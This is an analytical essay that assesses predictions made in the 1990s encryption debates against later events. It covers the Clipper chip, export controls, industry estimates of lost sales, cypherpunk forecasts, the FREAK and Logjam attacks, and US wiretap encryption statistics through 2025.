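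They reasoned that users would struggle to check what was on the list, and that only a policy decision would stop a government from adding to it. They thought courts might first order intimate pictures shared without consent to be blocked, and that copyright owners might then sue to have their material blocked. They expected authoritarian governments to look for political opponents, and text scanning to produce many false alarms. Europol, the EU's police agency, uses a list of about 5,000 words to search for talk of drugs and guns, and the same list on everyone's phone would presumably flag hunters, gun collectors and writers.

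This forecast about the scope of scanning depends on how courts and governments behave, and cryptographers have no special expertise in that. They did have some evidence, since the EU had already cited terrorism and organised crime as well as child abuse in its case for scanning. Monteiro observes that the objections to scanning go beyond security, which brings the cryptographers close to the civil libertarians. The forecast cannot be scored, because Apple abandoned the scanning plan it had announced in August 2021 and the EU has not made scanning of end-to-end encrypted messages compulsory.

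### The petition against Clipper

The civil libertarians' best-known predictions come from a letter to President Clinton dated 24 January 1994. Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR), a public interest group, organised the letter, and more than three dozen cryptographers, privacy campaigners and technology specialists signed it. They predicted that if Clipper went forward, "even on a voluntary basis", it would reduce privacy, slow innovation, make government less accountable and threaten the openness that the new networks needed (CPSR 1994). They also objected that agencies mainly concerned with surveillance had developed the plan in secret.

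CPSR then invited the public to add their names by e-mailing the words "I oppose Clipper" (CPSR, *Electronic Petition to Oppose Clipper*). By 29 April the petition had more than 47,000 signatures, nearly a thousand of them from government and military sites (CPSR, *Clipper Petition Delivered to White House*, 1994). The group also cited a Time/CNN poll in which 80% of Americans opposed the chip. Clipper was unpopular, but that does not make its opponents' predictions any more likely to be true.

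The petition predicted four harms if Clipper were to "go forward", and whether it did depends on what that phrase means. If it means that Clipper became the ordinary way to encrypt a call, that never happened and nobody can score the four predictions. If it means that the government adopted Clipper, that did happen, since its design became a voluntary federal standard and the government bought thousands of the devices. In that case, one of the signatories' claims was wrong. They had written that competing standards had little chance of surviving because of the government's influence in the market, but the competitors outlasted Clipper. The protest may have helped to bring that about, but the signatories still overestimated what government purchasing could do.

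Meredith Whittaker, president of the encrypted messaging service Signal, shares the campaigners' support for encryption but argues in Whittaker (2024), *AI, Encryption, and the Sins of the 90s*, that they treated government as the only threat to privacy and trusted companies too much. In 1997 the Clinton administration published a framework for online commerce that put no limits on companies' surveillance of their customers. Companies went on to collect more data than the government could have gathered itself, and officials could ask them for it. Whittaker acknowledges that some civil society groups warned of this at the time. Her criticism shows that privacy could shrink greatly even though Clipper had failed, but it doesn't refute the 1994 letter, whose signatories never promised that privacy would be safe without Clipper.

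Opponents of escrow also predicted that criminals would simply avoid it. Bart Preneel, a Belgian cryptographer who signed the 1994 letter, still makes a version of this argument three decades later. In *The ongoing crypto wars*, he lists among the objections that access will not help against smart criminals and spies. Freeh had conceded nearly as much to the Senate. The real disagreement was about how many criminals would bother to replace the encryption that came with their phones, which only widespread escrow could have shown directly.

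### A golden age of surveillance

Peter Swire and Kenesa Ahmad attacked the police case more directly, arguing in 2011 that investigators were entering a "golden age of surveillance". They developed the argument in a 2012 article. Swire had chaired the White House working group on encryption before the government relaxed export controls in 1999. Google, Intel and Microsoft, which all had a commercial interest in encryption, helped fund the article.

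Swire and Ahmad accepted that the police had lost some access because of encryption, but argued that three gains outweighed the loss. Mobile phones recorded where people went; calls, e-mails, texts and social networks revealed whom they knew; and banks, hospitals, advertisers and others kept detailed records that investigators could obtain and search by computer. Even a careful suspect could not ensure that all his associates were as careful.

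Swire and Ahmad asked whether a police agency should prefer the surveillance tools of 1990, when encryption did not hinder wiretaps, or those of 2011, when police faced some encryption but also had location data, contact records and new databases. They thought the 2011 tools were clearly better. They suggested that the police felt otherwise because people mind a loss more than they value an equal gain. Divisions that relied on wiretaps also had a reason to complain, while the gains often went to other divisions.

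They cited statistics from 2010, when American courts issued 3,194 wiretap orders. Police encountered encryption in only six cases and got the plain text in all of them. But those statistics predate end-to-end encryption by default on popular messaging apps. The figures may also miss cases in which police didn't seek an order because they knew they couldn't tap the service.

The claim did not depend on any new law, so it can be checked, and it is persuasive as a description of 2011. But choosing between 1990 and 2011 doesn't settle the policy question, because officials wanted both the new data and the old access. They could be much better off than in 1990 and still lose cases that a readable message would have solved. Comey's objection to metadata also applies, because a location record can put a suspect at a murder scene but can't show what he planned with a friend beforehand.

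### Lost sales

Industry's main predictions were about export controls, which were already in place. American firms warned that the controls would let foreign competitors sell stronger encryption and then win customers for their other products too. Swire and Ahmad report that American companies increasingly considered moving production abroad, and that the Pentagon came to worry about depending on encryption made overseas. In indexing testimony from 1994, EFF raised the industry's question of whether the limits were simply hurting American companies if the technology was already available worldwide.

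Export controls stayed in force for most of the 1990s, so the prediction of early losses can be checked if anyone recorded the sales. The longer-term prediction that foreign firms would overtake American ones is harder to judge because the government relaxed the controls before it had time to come true. Companies also warned that foreign customers would reject products containing the Clipper chip, but that prediction depended on the chip becoming standard, which it never did.

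People on both sides knew that online commerce might be worth a great deal. Whittaker quotes a 1996 Commerce Department estimate that it would reach nearly $1.4 trillion by 2003, and a Business Week estimate that it could add $10–20 billion to American GDP by 2002. To turn either figure into a forecast of losses, an analyst would also have to estimate how much of that business export controls would drive away.

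### The cypherpunks

Timothy May, a co-founder of the cypherpunks, handed out his Crypto Anarchist Manifesto at a cryptography conference in Santa Barbara in 1988. He expected encryption to strip governments of much of their power to tax and police. According to *What Happened to the Crypto Dream?, Part 1* (Narayanan, 2013), the academics mostly ignored him, although Wired magazine later championed the movement.

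In 1985 the cryptographer David Chaum described a system for paying with anonymous digital cash. Anyone who spent the same digital coin twice would reveal their own identity, so cheats could be identified without police work. Chaum's proposals also hinted at a way for people to build a reputation under a false name. Cypherpunks concluded that if strangers could trade and trust each other without being traceable, governments could not regulate their business or tax their income.

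May and Freeh both expected unbreakable encryption to weaken the state's hold on crime, but they disagreed about whether to welcome it. May's forecast did not depend on policy, because cypherpunks believed that governments could not stop the technology. Strong encryption has since spread, so his forecast can be checked, though he gave no date and did not say how much governments would weaken. By 2013, Narayanan had already judged the cypherpunk dream unrealised.

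### What a mixed panel expected

The National Research Council's panel came closest to being a neutral forecaster. Monteiro reports that critics of Clipper had feared the panel would favour the government because so many of its members had worked in intelligence or law enforcement. Thirteen of the 16 members had clearance to see classified material, and they concluded that the secret details mattered in particular cases but were not essential to the policy debate. This weakened any claim by officials that the public would agree with them if it knew what they knew.

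The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) made predictions unwelcome to both sides. It called widespread private use of encryption "inevitable in the long run". The panel thought export controls could slow the spread of products but not of knowledge, and that they might create strong foreign competitors. It also expected more criminals to use encryption, and predicted that some investigations and prosecutions would be "significantly impaired" if police could not read criminals' messages and files. But it pointed out that encryption also helps police by preventing crimes such as the theft of trade secrets.

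The panel judged that the advantages of wider use of encryption outweighed the disadvantages. It opposed any ban on encryption within the United States and recommended relaxing export controls gradually, partly to give the intelligence agencies time to adapt.

The panel's main forecasts can be checked, because they did not depend on escrow becoming law and the police did lose access to some evidence. They were also cautious enough to be hard to get wrong, since a few badly damaged cases would satisfy "some" and "in the long run" sets no date. The panel's claim that 56-bit keys were strong enough for most commercial purposes was riskier. An ordinary thief could not have afforded the custom-chip machine that could find such a key in six minutes, but a foreign government could, and the panel had named foreign governments among the threats to American companies.

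## How fast encryption spread, and whether controls held it back

Officials, cryptographers and cypherpunks disagreed about whether to welcome strong encryption, but most expected it to be everywhere before long. Freeh warned in 1997 that police might "soon" be unable to carry out lawful searches, and Abelson and colleagues thought an unregulated market would build strong encryption into many applications. In a 1997 student paper, *United States Encryption Export Policy*, Bocketti expected encryption to be available to all "very soon". The National Research Council was more careful. In 1996 it forecast a surge in demand, but acknowledged that market analysts had been making similar forecasts for years.

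Encryption became available to anyone who wanted it, but for a long time few people used it. Michael Nelson, whose job in the Clinton White House had been to persuade industry that Clipper was a good idea, made this point at the Internet Governance Forum (2015), a conference on internet policy. He recalled that encryption had not spread worldwide within five or six years, and that in 1998 he had predicted it would cover all communications by 2015. His prediction is one of the few in the dispute that gave a date. When he spoke, in November 2015, encryption covered about 45% of mobile network traffic, and 30% of the most popular websites offered HTTPS, the encrypted form of a web connection.

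### A long wait and a sudden jump

Diffie and Landau (2000) judged in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* that cryptography still protected only a "minuscule" share of the world's communications. Whitfield Diffie helped invent public-key cryptography, which lets two people who have never met agree on a secret key over an open line, so he was unlikely to understate its success.

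Strong encryption for email was available but not widely used. Philip Zimmermann's program Pretty Good Privacy, or PGP, appeared on the internet in the early 1990s with far longer keys than the export rules allowed. Prosecutors investigated for more than a year and then dropped the case. Anyone could now send email that the police could not read, but Landau writes in *The Conflict over Cryptography* that PGP was too awkward for ordinary users. She also recalls that many computer scientists expected an avalanche of end-to-end encryption tools when the government relaxed its export rules, but it did not come.

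Online shopping was the exception. Narayanan distinguishes encryption for security, such as protecting a credit card number, from encryption for privacy. The buyer, the shop and the bank all benefit from encrypting a card number because they all want to keep it from thieves. But the company that carries private messages may prefer to be able to read them, and so may the government. By 2013 he considered encryption for security extremely successful but had little good to say about the record of encryption for privacy.

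Encryption spread to the rest of the web later, protecting about 40% of internet traffic in 2016 and 80% in 2019, according to figures Monteiro cites. The 2015 figure for mobile networks is slightly higher than the 2016 figure because they measure different traffic. This growth mattered less to the police than it might seem, because a court could still order the company at the other end of the connection to hand over the data.

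The widespread encryption that officials had feared in the 1990s arrived quickly with phones and messaging apps. After Apple's September 2014 software update, nobody could open 90 to 95% of the data on an iPhone without the owner's passcode. WhatsApp extended end-to-end encryption across its service in 2016, when it was carrying more than 100 million voice calls a day.

That is 17 years after Freeh's "soon" for phones and nearly 19 for messages. A senator listening in 1997 would have understood him to mean a few years at most, so his forecast that strong encryption would spread came true, but much later than its wording implied. Monteiro calls the officials' fears of the 1990s exaggerated, which is fair as a judgment of their timing. The encryption pioneers were no better at predicting the timing. Monteiro quotes Laura DeNardis, a scholar of internet governance, who thinks the designers of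 the 1970s standards could never have predicted that encryption would spread so slowly.

### Why defaults mattered more than availability

In the mid-1990s, export rules seem to have weakened the encryption many Americans used, even though Americans could legally buy encryption of any strength. Netscape sold a boxed version of its web browser that could use 128-bit keys, and also offered a version for download. Foreigners could download it too, so Netscape limited that version to the 40-bit encryption that export rules allowed. The National Research Council reported that far more Americans used the weaker version because it was so much easier to get. Microsoft shipped a version of its Windows NT operating system with a 40-bit module that American customers could replace with a stronger one, but the Council expected that many never would.

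Few people shop for encryption, because they want a browser or a word processor and encryption only protects their work. Nelson compared it to antibiotics because users cannot see whether it is working and have to trust that it is.

Messages add a further difficulty, since both people need the same tool. If 5% of people install an encryption program, regardless of whom they write to, both people will have it in only one in 400 conversations. The real figure is higher because users cluster among friends and colleagues, but early users still gain almost nothing. Diffie and Landau made the same point about investment, noting that the costs come first and that most of the benefit is lost without nearly universal coverage. A company can avoid this problem by switching encryption on for all its users at once.

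Ted Hardie of the Internet Architecture Board, a group of engineers who work on the internet's protocols, gave the 2015 conference two more reasons for encrypting by default. If everyone uses encryption, nobody attracts suspicion by using it. And a company that gives it to everyone has to make it easy to use, or its support staff will get more calls than they can handle.

Relaxing the export rules could not produce such a decision, because it removed an obstacle but gave companies no reason to act. Apple had its own reasons. Landau points out that the company made its money from hardware and had little use for its customers' data, while thieves had begun to steal phones for the personal information on them. Apple also wanted to sell to corporations, which care about lost phones. In 2008, five years before the Snowden disclosures, it began work on a phone that only its owner could open. The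 disclosures gave other companies a motive too.

Default encryption also changed the argument about criminals. Frank Pace, a police sergeant from Phoenix, told the conference that people could no longer say most criminals were not smart enough to use encryption, because they would be using it anyway. Denning and Litt had correctly assumed in the 1990s that criminals would use whatever came with the product, but they were wrong about how soon products would come with strong encryption.

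### How the export rules worked

For most of the 1990s, American law classed encryption that kept data secret as a munition. Exporters needed a State Department licence, which could take weeks or months, and had to name the final customer. Software firms that sold through resellers often didn't know who that was. A product avoided these requirements if the State Department moved it to the Commerce Department's list, where one review was normally enough.

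In 1992 the NSA and the Commerce Department reached a deal with RSA Data Security, a cryptographic software maker. Products that used two of the company's ciphers with keys of no more than 40 bits would get quick export approval. Such products usually also need a public key to agree on the secret key. Public keys have to be much longer than secret keys because attackers can use mathematical shortcuts instead of trying every possibility. The rules capped public keys at 512 bits.

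The National Research Council looked for an analysis behind the 40-bit export limit, found none, and suspected a political compromise. The limit soon looked weak. In the summer of 1995 Damien Doligez, of the French research institute INRIA, used about 120 workstations and a few larger computers to find a 40-bit key in eight days. The key protected a test order to Netscape's online shop, made with an invented name and address. In January 1996 an MIT student also found a 40-bit key in eight days, using a single graphics computer that cost $83,000.

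Even so, 40-bit encryption could have made interception harder for the NSA if many people had used it. Diffie and Landau explain that an interception system has a fraction of a second to decide whether a message is worth recording. Encryption itself marks a message as interesting when it is rare, but if many messages are encrypted, the system has to store far too much, even if the cipher is weak.

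The rules were also clumsy about what counted as an export. In 1994 Philip Karn asked the State Department about a cryptography textbook and its accompanying disks. The department chose not to regulate the book but classed the disks as a defence article.

Export controls affected encryption inside the United States through business decisions. American technology firms made about half their sales abroad. Writing a second version of a program with a shorter key was cheap, but marketing, supporting and maintaining two versions was not. Diffie and Landau add that selling a stronger version at home made it clear to foreign customers that theirs was inferior. So firms tended to build one product that would pass export review. Distributors were also cautious with products that the rules did not restrict. Most websites that distributed Kerberos, a program for checking users' identities, removed all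 its encryption code to avoid trouble, even though the identity checks depended on that code.

The FBI told the Council in December 1995 that export controls had probably held down sales of encryption to Americans and slowed its spread. This was a large effect for export controls to have, since the government had no legal power to restrict encryption at home.

The government loosened the export rules in stages. From 1997 companies could export 56-bit products if they promised to develop key recovery. The government dropped that condition in September 1998, and the rule that followed also let firms sell 128-bit products to banks, health organisations and online merchants in selected countries, according to the Bureau of Export Administration's *2000 Foreign Policy Report* (2000). By then customers everywhere wanted 128-bit products. In 1999 a bill to relax the controls passed five committees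 of the House of Representatives. On 16 September Vice President Al Gore announced that the administration would change the rules itself, and from 14 January 2000 key length hardly affected whether a product could be exported.

The United States still restricted sales to foreign governments and required companies to submit most products for a one-time technical review. The Department of Commerce received 915 review requests in its 2002 financial year and put nearly 75% of the products in the category with the fewest export restrictions.

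### What industry said it would lose

Industry groups fought the controls with estimates of lost business, which differed enormously.

| Estimate | Period | Amount | What it counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software Publishers Association, citing a survey | 1993 | $160 million | Losses that companies knew about |
| Business Software Alliance, 1993 | Then current | $6–9 billion | Revenue "at risk" |
| Computer Systems Policy Project, 1995 | 2000 | $3–6 billion | Possible loss of sales of cryptographic products |
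| Computer Systems Policy Project, 1995 | 2000 | $30–60 billion | Possible loss of sales of the computer systems around them |
| Economic Strategy Institute, 1998 | 1998–2002 | $35–95 billion | Direct losses and effects on the wider economy |

The best-known estimate of lost sales came from a Computer Systems Policy Project study, paid for by thirteen large companies, including IBM and AT&T. It put the losses at up to 30% of the $200 billion in computer system sales that American firms expected in 2000, or $60 billion, according to a newspaper brief reposted by DRG (1996), *Encryption sales ban costs U.S. $60 billion*. The estimate makes sense only if customers who could not get strong encryption from an American firm would buy the entire computer system elsewhere. Some would have, but 30% was the maximum possible loss, and the headline reported it as a cost. Reason's *Confronting a Crisis*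 then described the $60 billion as sales that encryption manufacturers could lose, which was ten times the study's own upper figure for cryptographic products.

*White House encryption strategy would cost $35B* (Gillogly, 1998) summarises a cost estimate by the Economic Strategy Institute, a think tank. The estimate's main author called it the first systematic one from outside the industry. It included indirect losses, such as those of companies that avoided cheaper networks because they worried about security. Stanford University's *Current Risks* gives the full range and reports that the institute also counted weaker confidence in online commerce and lower demand for network equipment. These effects are all plausible, but estimating them requires guessing what people would have done under other rules.

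The National Research Council concluded that it could not determine the size of the affected market to within a factor of 100. It explained that a "lost sale" is hard to define. A foreign customer who never invites an American firm to bid may be avoiding the export rules or may find American products expensive, and customers seldom tell firms why they lost a sale. Some losses were definite. One company told the Council, through its trade association, that it had lost a third of its revenue because it could not sell 56-bit encryption to a foreign firm.

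Lost sales also overstate the damage to the country. The Congressional Research Service (2000) noted that the economic cost of an export control is the lost gain from trade, which is usually a fraction of the lost sales. It reported estimates of between $500 million and $14 billion for all American export controls. The Economic Strategy Institute's range works out to $7–19 billion a year for encryption alone. The two ranges measure different things, but the gap between them suggests that the estimates depended heavily on the method.

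American firms then prospered. Microsoft's annual revenue rose from about $6 billion in 1995 to about $23 billion in 2000. Online retail grew from $100 million in 1994 to more than $250 billion in 2009, according to the Niskanen Center (2015), a Washington think tank. The five companies that Landau lists as dominating the internet economy are all American. So the feared foreign takeover did not happen, and the controls of the 1990s did not stop American firms from leading the market that followed.

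None of this refutes the estimates, because companies can grow quickly and still lose sales. The Computer Systems Policy Project's forecast cannot be checked, because the government relaxed the rules two weeks into the year it covered. The losses that companies could name in 1993 came to half a percent of the $32 billion packaged-software market. That figure is surely too low, because firms never hear about most of the sales they miss, but it is the only one in the table based on events that had already happened.

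### Whether the controls bought time

The NSA expected controls to slow the spread of encryption, not stop it. Senior intelligence officials told the National Research Council that their ability to intercept communications would inevitably shrink in the long run. The controls did well at delaying this. Diffie and Landau, who opposed the policy, concluded that it had succeeded for forty of its fifty years.

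Critics replied that foreign firms already sold the same thing. Trusted Information Systems, an American security company, had counted 1,181 encryption products worldwide by March 1996. Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues (1999), in *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products*, found 805 made outside the United States, in 35 countries. But these counts measure only availability. The Council examined brochures for some of the foreign products and found a British one that accepted a one-character password and an Israeli one with a "super-password" supplied by the vendor. It had no reason to think that American stand-alone products were better. Hardly any foreign firms offered encryption inside everyday software, a market that American firms dominated.

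The Council therefore concluded that the controls had slowed the use of encryption worldwide, but suspected that indifference to security explained some of the delay. Later events suggest that indifference, or at least the lack of a commercial motive, explained much of it. If the controls had been the main obstacle to private encryption, its use should have surged after January 2000, but the surge took another 14 years.

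The controls' effects may have outlasted them. Once organisations have installed a system, new software has to work with it, so email and telephone networks that grew up without encryption were hard to change later. The Council made this general point about software in 1996. Nobody can properly test whether the controls had this lasting effect without a comparable country that had no such rules in those years. The controls most likely delayed encryption in browsers and business software by several years in the 1990s, and had much less to do with the slow start of encrypted messaging after that.

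The two agencies used the time differently. According to Landau, the NSA agreed not to oppose looser rules, and in return got support for expanding its ability to break into foreign computers. It had found that even countries without much technical skill were adopting strong encryption, so interception alone was no longer enough. The FBI disliked the change and feared that its wiretaps would soon be useless. The wiretaps remained useful, at least at first, but the bureau spent the extra years asking Congress for a law on access, which never passed.

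### The bill that arrived in 2015

After 2000 there was no legal reason to keep supporting weak "export-grade" encryption, but many websites did, often so that old browsers would still work. When a browser connects to a secure website, the two choose an encryption method that both support. Designers in the 1990s included export-grade methods among the options, with public keys of no more than 512 bits, so that American companies could sell their products abroad.

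In March 2015 researchers announced an attack called FREAK. An attacker who controls part of the connection changes the browser's opening request to ask for export-grade encryption. The server sends a weak key, and a browser with a particular bug accepts it even though it never requested one. The attacker works out the secret half of the key and can then read or alter the traffic. Servers usually kept the same export-grade key until they restarted, so breaking one key could expose many visitors.

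Researchers used the FREAK attack on the NSA's own website for around $100, according to Virus Bulletin's *FREAK attack takes HTTPS connections back to 1990s security* (2015). They could insert content into the site but gained no access to the agency's internal network. Computer scientists at the University of Michigan (2015) scanned the whole public internet and found that 36.7% of secure servers with certificates that browsers trusted still accepted export-grade keys. About a week later, the share had fallen to 6.5%. The popular sites still at risk on 10 March included those of the US Senate and the University of Michigan.

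A related attack, Logjam, followed the same year. *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues, 2019) describes how it targets Diffie-Hellman, a method by which two computers agree on a key using a large public prime number. The export version limited the prime to 512 bits. The server's signed reply did not state whether it belonged to the export or the normal version, so an attacker could pass off an export reply as part of a normal connection. Most of the work of breaking a connection depends only on the prime, so it has to be done only once for each prime. This took the researchers a week, after which they could break an individual connection in about 70 seconds. Among the million most popular sites, 8.4% of the secure ones were open to the attack, and two primes accounted for 92% of those vulnerable sites.

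Adrian (2016), in *A Retrospective On The Use of Export Cryptography*, argued that FREAK would not have existed if the government had lifted its rules before the designers drafted the protocol. That is right about the weak ciphers, but FREAK also required programming errors, and both attacks required administrators to leave old settings unchanged for 15 years. Researchers found and demonstrated the attacks, but how much real theft they allowed is unknown. The National Research Council had warned in 1996 that attackers would look for the weakest point and that weak encryption sold abroad would provide one. The industry's estimates counted sales and left out this kind of harm.

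### The cypherpunks and the state

The cypherpunks' claim that governments could not stop encryption came true in most democracies, though later than they hoped. Landau notes that Russia and China strongly restrict encryption.

Their larger claim, that encryption would then weaken the state, has not come true so far. Governments of rich countries still collect about a third of national income in tax, at least as large a share as when May handed out his manifesto in 1988. Narayanan thought this was because most citizens of democracies broadly accept their governments and do not want tools for escaping them. The more ambitious schemes also needed many discontented users at once, and they still depended on the physical world at some point. Thieves can steal digital cash by breaking into a computer, and a seller on an anonymous market still has to post the parcel.

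In 2013 he also wrote that Bitcoin had had essentially no effect on society. That no longer holds, since the currency has grown enormously and dark-web markets and ransomware gangs take payment in it. But most people who own it bought it as an investment, many of them through companies that governments license and tax, which is very different from what May envisioned.

The way encryption finally spread also helped governments. A few very large companies switched it on for everyone, whereas the cypherpunks had imagined individuals running their own software, and governments can give orders to companies. Britain's secret order to Apple led the company to withdraw its strongest cloud encryption from British users. Where governments cannot get access through the company, some hack the phone. Landau describes how customers of the Israeli firm NSO Group have used its spyware against journalists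 and political opponents for more than a decade.

By the standard set for this dispute, the cypherpunk forecast was partly right, but it failed on the point its believers cared about most. At the 2015 conference, the human rights lawyer Carly Nyst made a more modest forecast about encryption and state power. She imagined that Britain would pass its new surveillance bill and use it against technology companies, that the companies would fight back in court, and that Europe's highest courts would rule against the government within ten years. Britain passed the law, and Apple is fighting an order in court, but the ten years have passed and no judge has decided whether the order was lawful.

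## Whether encryption stopped police from investigating

Strong encryption became the default on phones and in the largest messaging app between 2014 and 2016, which made the warnings of Freeh and Comey testable. American statistics on how often police encounter data they can't read are fairly good for wiretaps but poor for phones. Nobody systematically counts the investigations that failed because police could not read the data.

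### The courts' count of wiretaps

Congress amended the wiretap law to require prosecutors, starting with 2000, to report whether police had encountered encryption on a wiretap and whether it had kept them from reading the messages. In the first year, the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts, which compiles these reports for Congress, counted encryption in 22 of 1,190 wiretaps, and police had read the messages in all 22.

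By 2011, police had encountered encryption on wiretaps 109 times and had got past it every time, according to The Verge Today's *Government wiretaps foiled by encryption for the first time*. The Administrative Office's *Wiretap Report 2012* recorded the first four failures. The table's total for 2000 to 2011 is the sum of yearly figures from *Title III Wiretap Orders*, compiled by the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American campaign group. The later figures come from the Administrative Office.

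| Year | Wiretaps authorised | Encryption encountered | Police could not read | Unread share of all wiretaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000–2011 | 23,204 | 109 | 0 | 0% |
| 2012 | 3,395 | 15 | 4 | 0.1% |
| 2013 | 3,576 | 41 | 9 | 0.3% |
| 2014 | 3,554 | 25 | 4 | 0.1% |
| 2015 | 4,148 | 13 | 11 | 0.3% |
| 2016 | 3,168 | 125 | 101 | 3.2% |
| 2017 | 3,813 | 159 | 134 | 3.5% |
| 2018 | 2,937 | 220 | 192 | 6.5% |
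| 2019 | 3,225 | 464 | 438 | 13.6% |
| 2020 | 2,377 | 398 | 383 | 16.1% |
| 2021 | 2,245 | 359 | 332 | 14.8% |
| 2022 | 2,406 | 478 | 441 | 18.3% |
| 2023 | 2,101 | 472 | 425 | 20.2% |
| 2024 | 2,297 | 608 | 533 | 23.2% |
| 2025 | 1,735 | 525 | 486 | 28.0% |

The four failures in 2012 may include wiretaps from earlier years, and the encryption figures for 2013 cover only state wiretaps, but neither affects the pattern.

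The number of wiretaps that police could not read rose from 11 in 2015 to 101 in 2016, the year WhatsApp extended end-to-end encryption to all its users. Police had also become much less able to get past encryption, failing in 4 of 25 cases in 2014 and 11 of 13 in 2015. In 2025 they failed in 486 (217 state and 269 federal) of 525 cases, according to the office's *Wiretap Report 2025*. The failure rate probably rose because older products often left a way in, such as a weak cipher or a company that held the key, and end-to-end encryption seldom does.

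Denning's 1994 warning can be read as predicting that within ten years of most phones encrypting by default, police would be unable to read at least a quarter of the wiretaps and phone searches that courts approve. This came true for wiretaps in 2025, at about the end of the ten years. In 1992 the FBI made a more drastic forecast, that no more than 40% of wiretaps would be intelligible within three years. That has still not happened after 33 years.

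### Critics who trusted the low numbers

Until 2016 the wiretap figures supported the FBI's critics. When the 2013 count came out, Matt Blaze, who had found the flaws in the Clipper chip, joked that the "cryptapocalypse" predicted in the 1990s had arrived in 0.25% of wiretaps, as Tech Monitor reported. Motherboard's *Data Shows Little Evidence for FBI's Concerns About Criminals Going Dark* (2015) contrasted Comey's complaints with the four wiretaps that encryption had defeated in 2014. The Mercatus Center, a research institute at George Mason University, calculated that encryption had defeated police in 15 wiretap orders, or 0.046% of the total.

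The 2015 count led to the boldest conclusions. EPIC's *Wiretaps Increase Sharply in 2015, No Evidence of Government Surveillance "Going Dark"* (2016) and The Intercept's *Official Tally of Wiretaps Belies Government Scare Stories About Encryption* (2016) both put their conclusions in the headline and stressed that police had encountered encryption less often than in 2014. But the number of wiretaps police could not read had risen from 4 to 11, which Motherboard noted was a record.

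The 2015 count was also incomplete. A year later, prosecutors reported another 39 encrypted wiretaps from previous years, and police had failed to read 32 of them, according to the *Wiretap Report 2016*. Those 32 failures are nearly three times the 11 that the critics had cited, though some may date from before 2015.

The critics described the past accurately enough, but they mistakenly treated it as evidence about a change that had barely begun. WhatsApp had finished its switch less than three months before The Intercept's article, so no figure for 2015 could reflect it. The same weakness was worse in the Mercatus average, which pooled the first years of failure with more than a decade in which hardly any suspect used strong encryption. By 2025 the unread share was about a hundred times what it had been when EPIC found no evidence of a problem.

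### How far to trust the count

Prosecutors had filed no report for 329 of the 1,735 wiretaps in 2025. Wiretaps without a report are not counted in the encryption column, so 28% is too low if any of them were unreadable. Among wiretaps with a report, the unreadable share was 35%. If all the unreported wiretaps were unreadable too, the share would be 47%, the highest consistent with the official numbers. A larger share of reports was missing in earlier years. In 2015 prosecutors had filed no report for 1,369 wiretaps, a third of the total, according to the *Wiretap Report 2015*.

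Late reports change the totals too. The office first counted 3,395 wiretaps for 2012, but a decade later the *Wiretap Report 2022* gave 4,979 for the same year. By then the office was also leaving out reports that failed its quality checks, but some errors still got through. The U.S. Courts' *2023 Wiretap Report* (2024) put the average cost of a wiretap in 2023 at about $1.7 million because it included a reported cost of $4.5 billion for wiretaps in Suffolk, New York, roughly two-fifths of the FBI's annual budget.

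Phone companies' figures do not match the courts' either. In *Wiretap Numbers Don't Add Up* (2015), the lawyer Albert Gidari pointed out that four companies had reported about 10,700 wiretap demands in 2014, three times the official total. Companies may count each extension of an order as a new demand, but the courts recorded only 1,532 extensions that year, so extensions would explain less than half of the gap.

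Comey and Sally Yates, the deputy attorney general, argued in 2015 that the count was a poor measure of the problem, and the FBI said that agents often do not apply for a wiretap if they expect encryption, according to The Washington Times (2016). This is plausible, since a wiretap costs tens of thousands of dollars and the application takes weeks of work, and it would mean that the figures understate the loss. Agents giving up on applications could explain part of the fall in authorised wiretaps since 2015, from 4,148 to 1,735, but there were other causes. California courts approved half as many in 2016 as the year before, and the Drug Enforcement Administration's total dropped from 1,157 to 416 in 2025 after it cleared a backlog. The count also excludes wiretaps for foreign intelligence, where a failure might matter most.

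The count may also exaggerate the loss in other ways. Blaze complained that he had never understood what the courts meant by "encountering" encryption. A wiretap on one phone can pick up ordinary calls and texts that police can understand, along with WhatsApp traffic they can't read. The published totals do not distinguish a wiretap that produced nothing readable from one that missed a single app. In 2015, 94% of installed wiretaps were conventional telephone wiretaps. By 2025 that share had fallen to 49%, and the rest were wiretaps on other communications, hidden microphones or combinations. As police try to intercept more kinds of traffic, they will encounter encryption more often even if suspects' habits stay the same.

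Changes in the mix of crimes explain less of the rise in the percentage of unreadable wiretaps than they seem to. Wiretaps with drugs as the most serious offence fell from 79% of the total in 2015 to 51% in 2025, but if cases that combine drugs with other offences are included, the share barely changed, from 84% to 83%. The fall in the total number of wiretaps matters more, because it raises the percentage that were unreadable. If there had been as many wiretaps in 2025 as in 2015, the 486 unreadable ones would have been 12% of the total.

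Arrests give a rough idea of whether wiretaps still work. Prosecutors attributed 4,448 arrests to the wiretaps of 2015 and 5,633 to the much smaller number of wiretaps in 2025. Convictions fell from 590 to 503. These numbers are erratic, since one Florida circuit accounted for 869 of the arrests in 2025 and one Oklahoma court for 5,057 of those in 2016. Police may also now apply for wiretaps only where they expect them to succeed. Still, arrests have not collapsed, as they should have if encryption had made wiretaps useless.

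### Counting locked phones

Wiretaps provide a small part of the evidence police collect from phones. The research group Upturn found in *Mass Extraction* (2020) that just 44 American police agencies had copied data from about 50,000 phones between 2015 and 2019. Judges nationwide authorised about 17,300 wiretaps in the same years. Yet no law requires anyone to count how often encryption blocks a phone search.

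That is also why nobody can check the growth rate that Denning and Baugh suggested in 1997. Even their lower rate, 50% a year, implied about 14,000 to 29,000 American computer forensics cases with encryption in 2006. Testing this would have required a national record of which forensic examinations encountered encryption. State and local agencies do most examinations and report to no central body, and the FBI kept changing what it counted. Denning had recommended in 1997 that the government collect data on case outcomes. Three years later, Congress ordered such a count for wiretaps but not for computers. In 2016 the blog emptywheel complained in a post's title that the FBI still was not counting how often encryption hindered its investigations.

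According to Motherboard, the FBI said it had received about 4,000 devices for forensic analysis between October 2015 and March 2016 and could not unlock about 500 of them. That is one in eight, or around 1,000 locked devices a year at that rate.

The number then rose sharply. In October 2017 Christopher Wray, Comey's successor, told a conference of police chiefs that the FBI had failed to get into more than 6,900 devices in eleven months. By January 2018 he was putting the figure at 7,775 for the full fiscal year, more than half of the devices the bureau had tried to open. He called this a major public safety issue, and FBI and Justice Department officials repeated the figure to Congress and the public.

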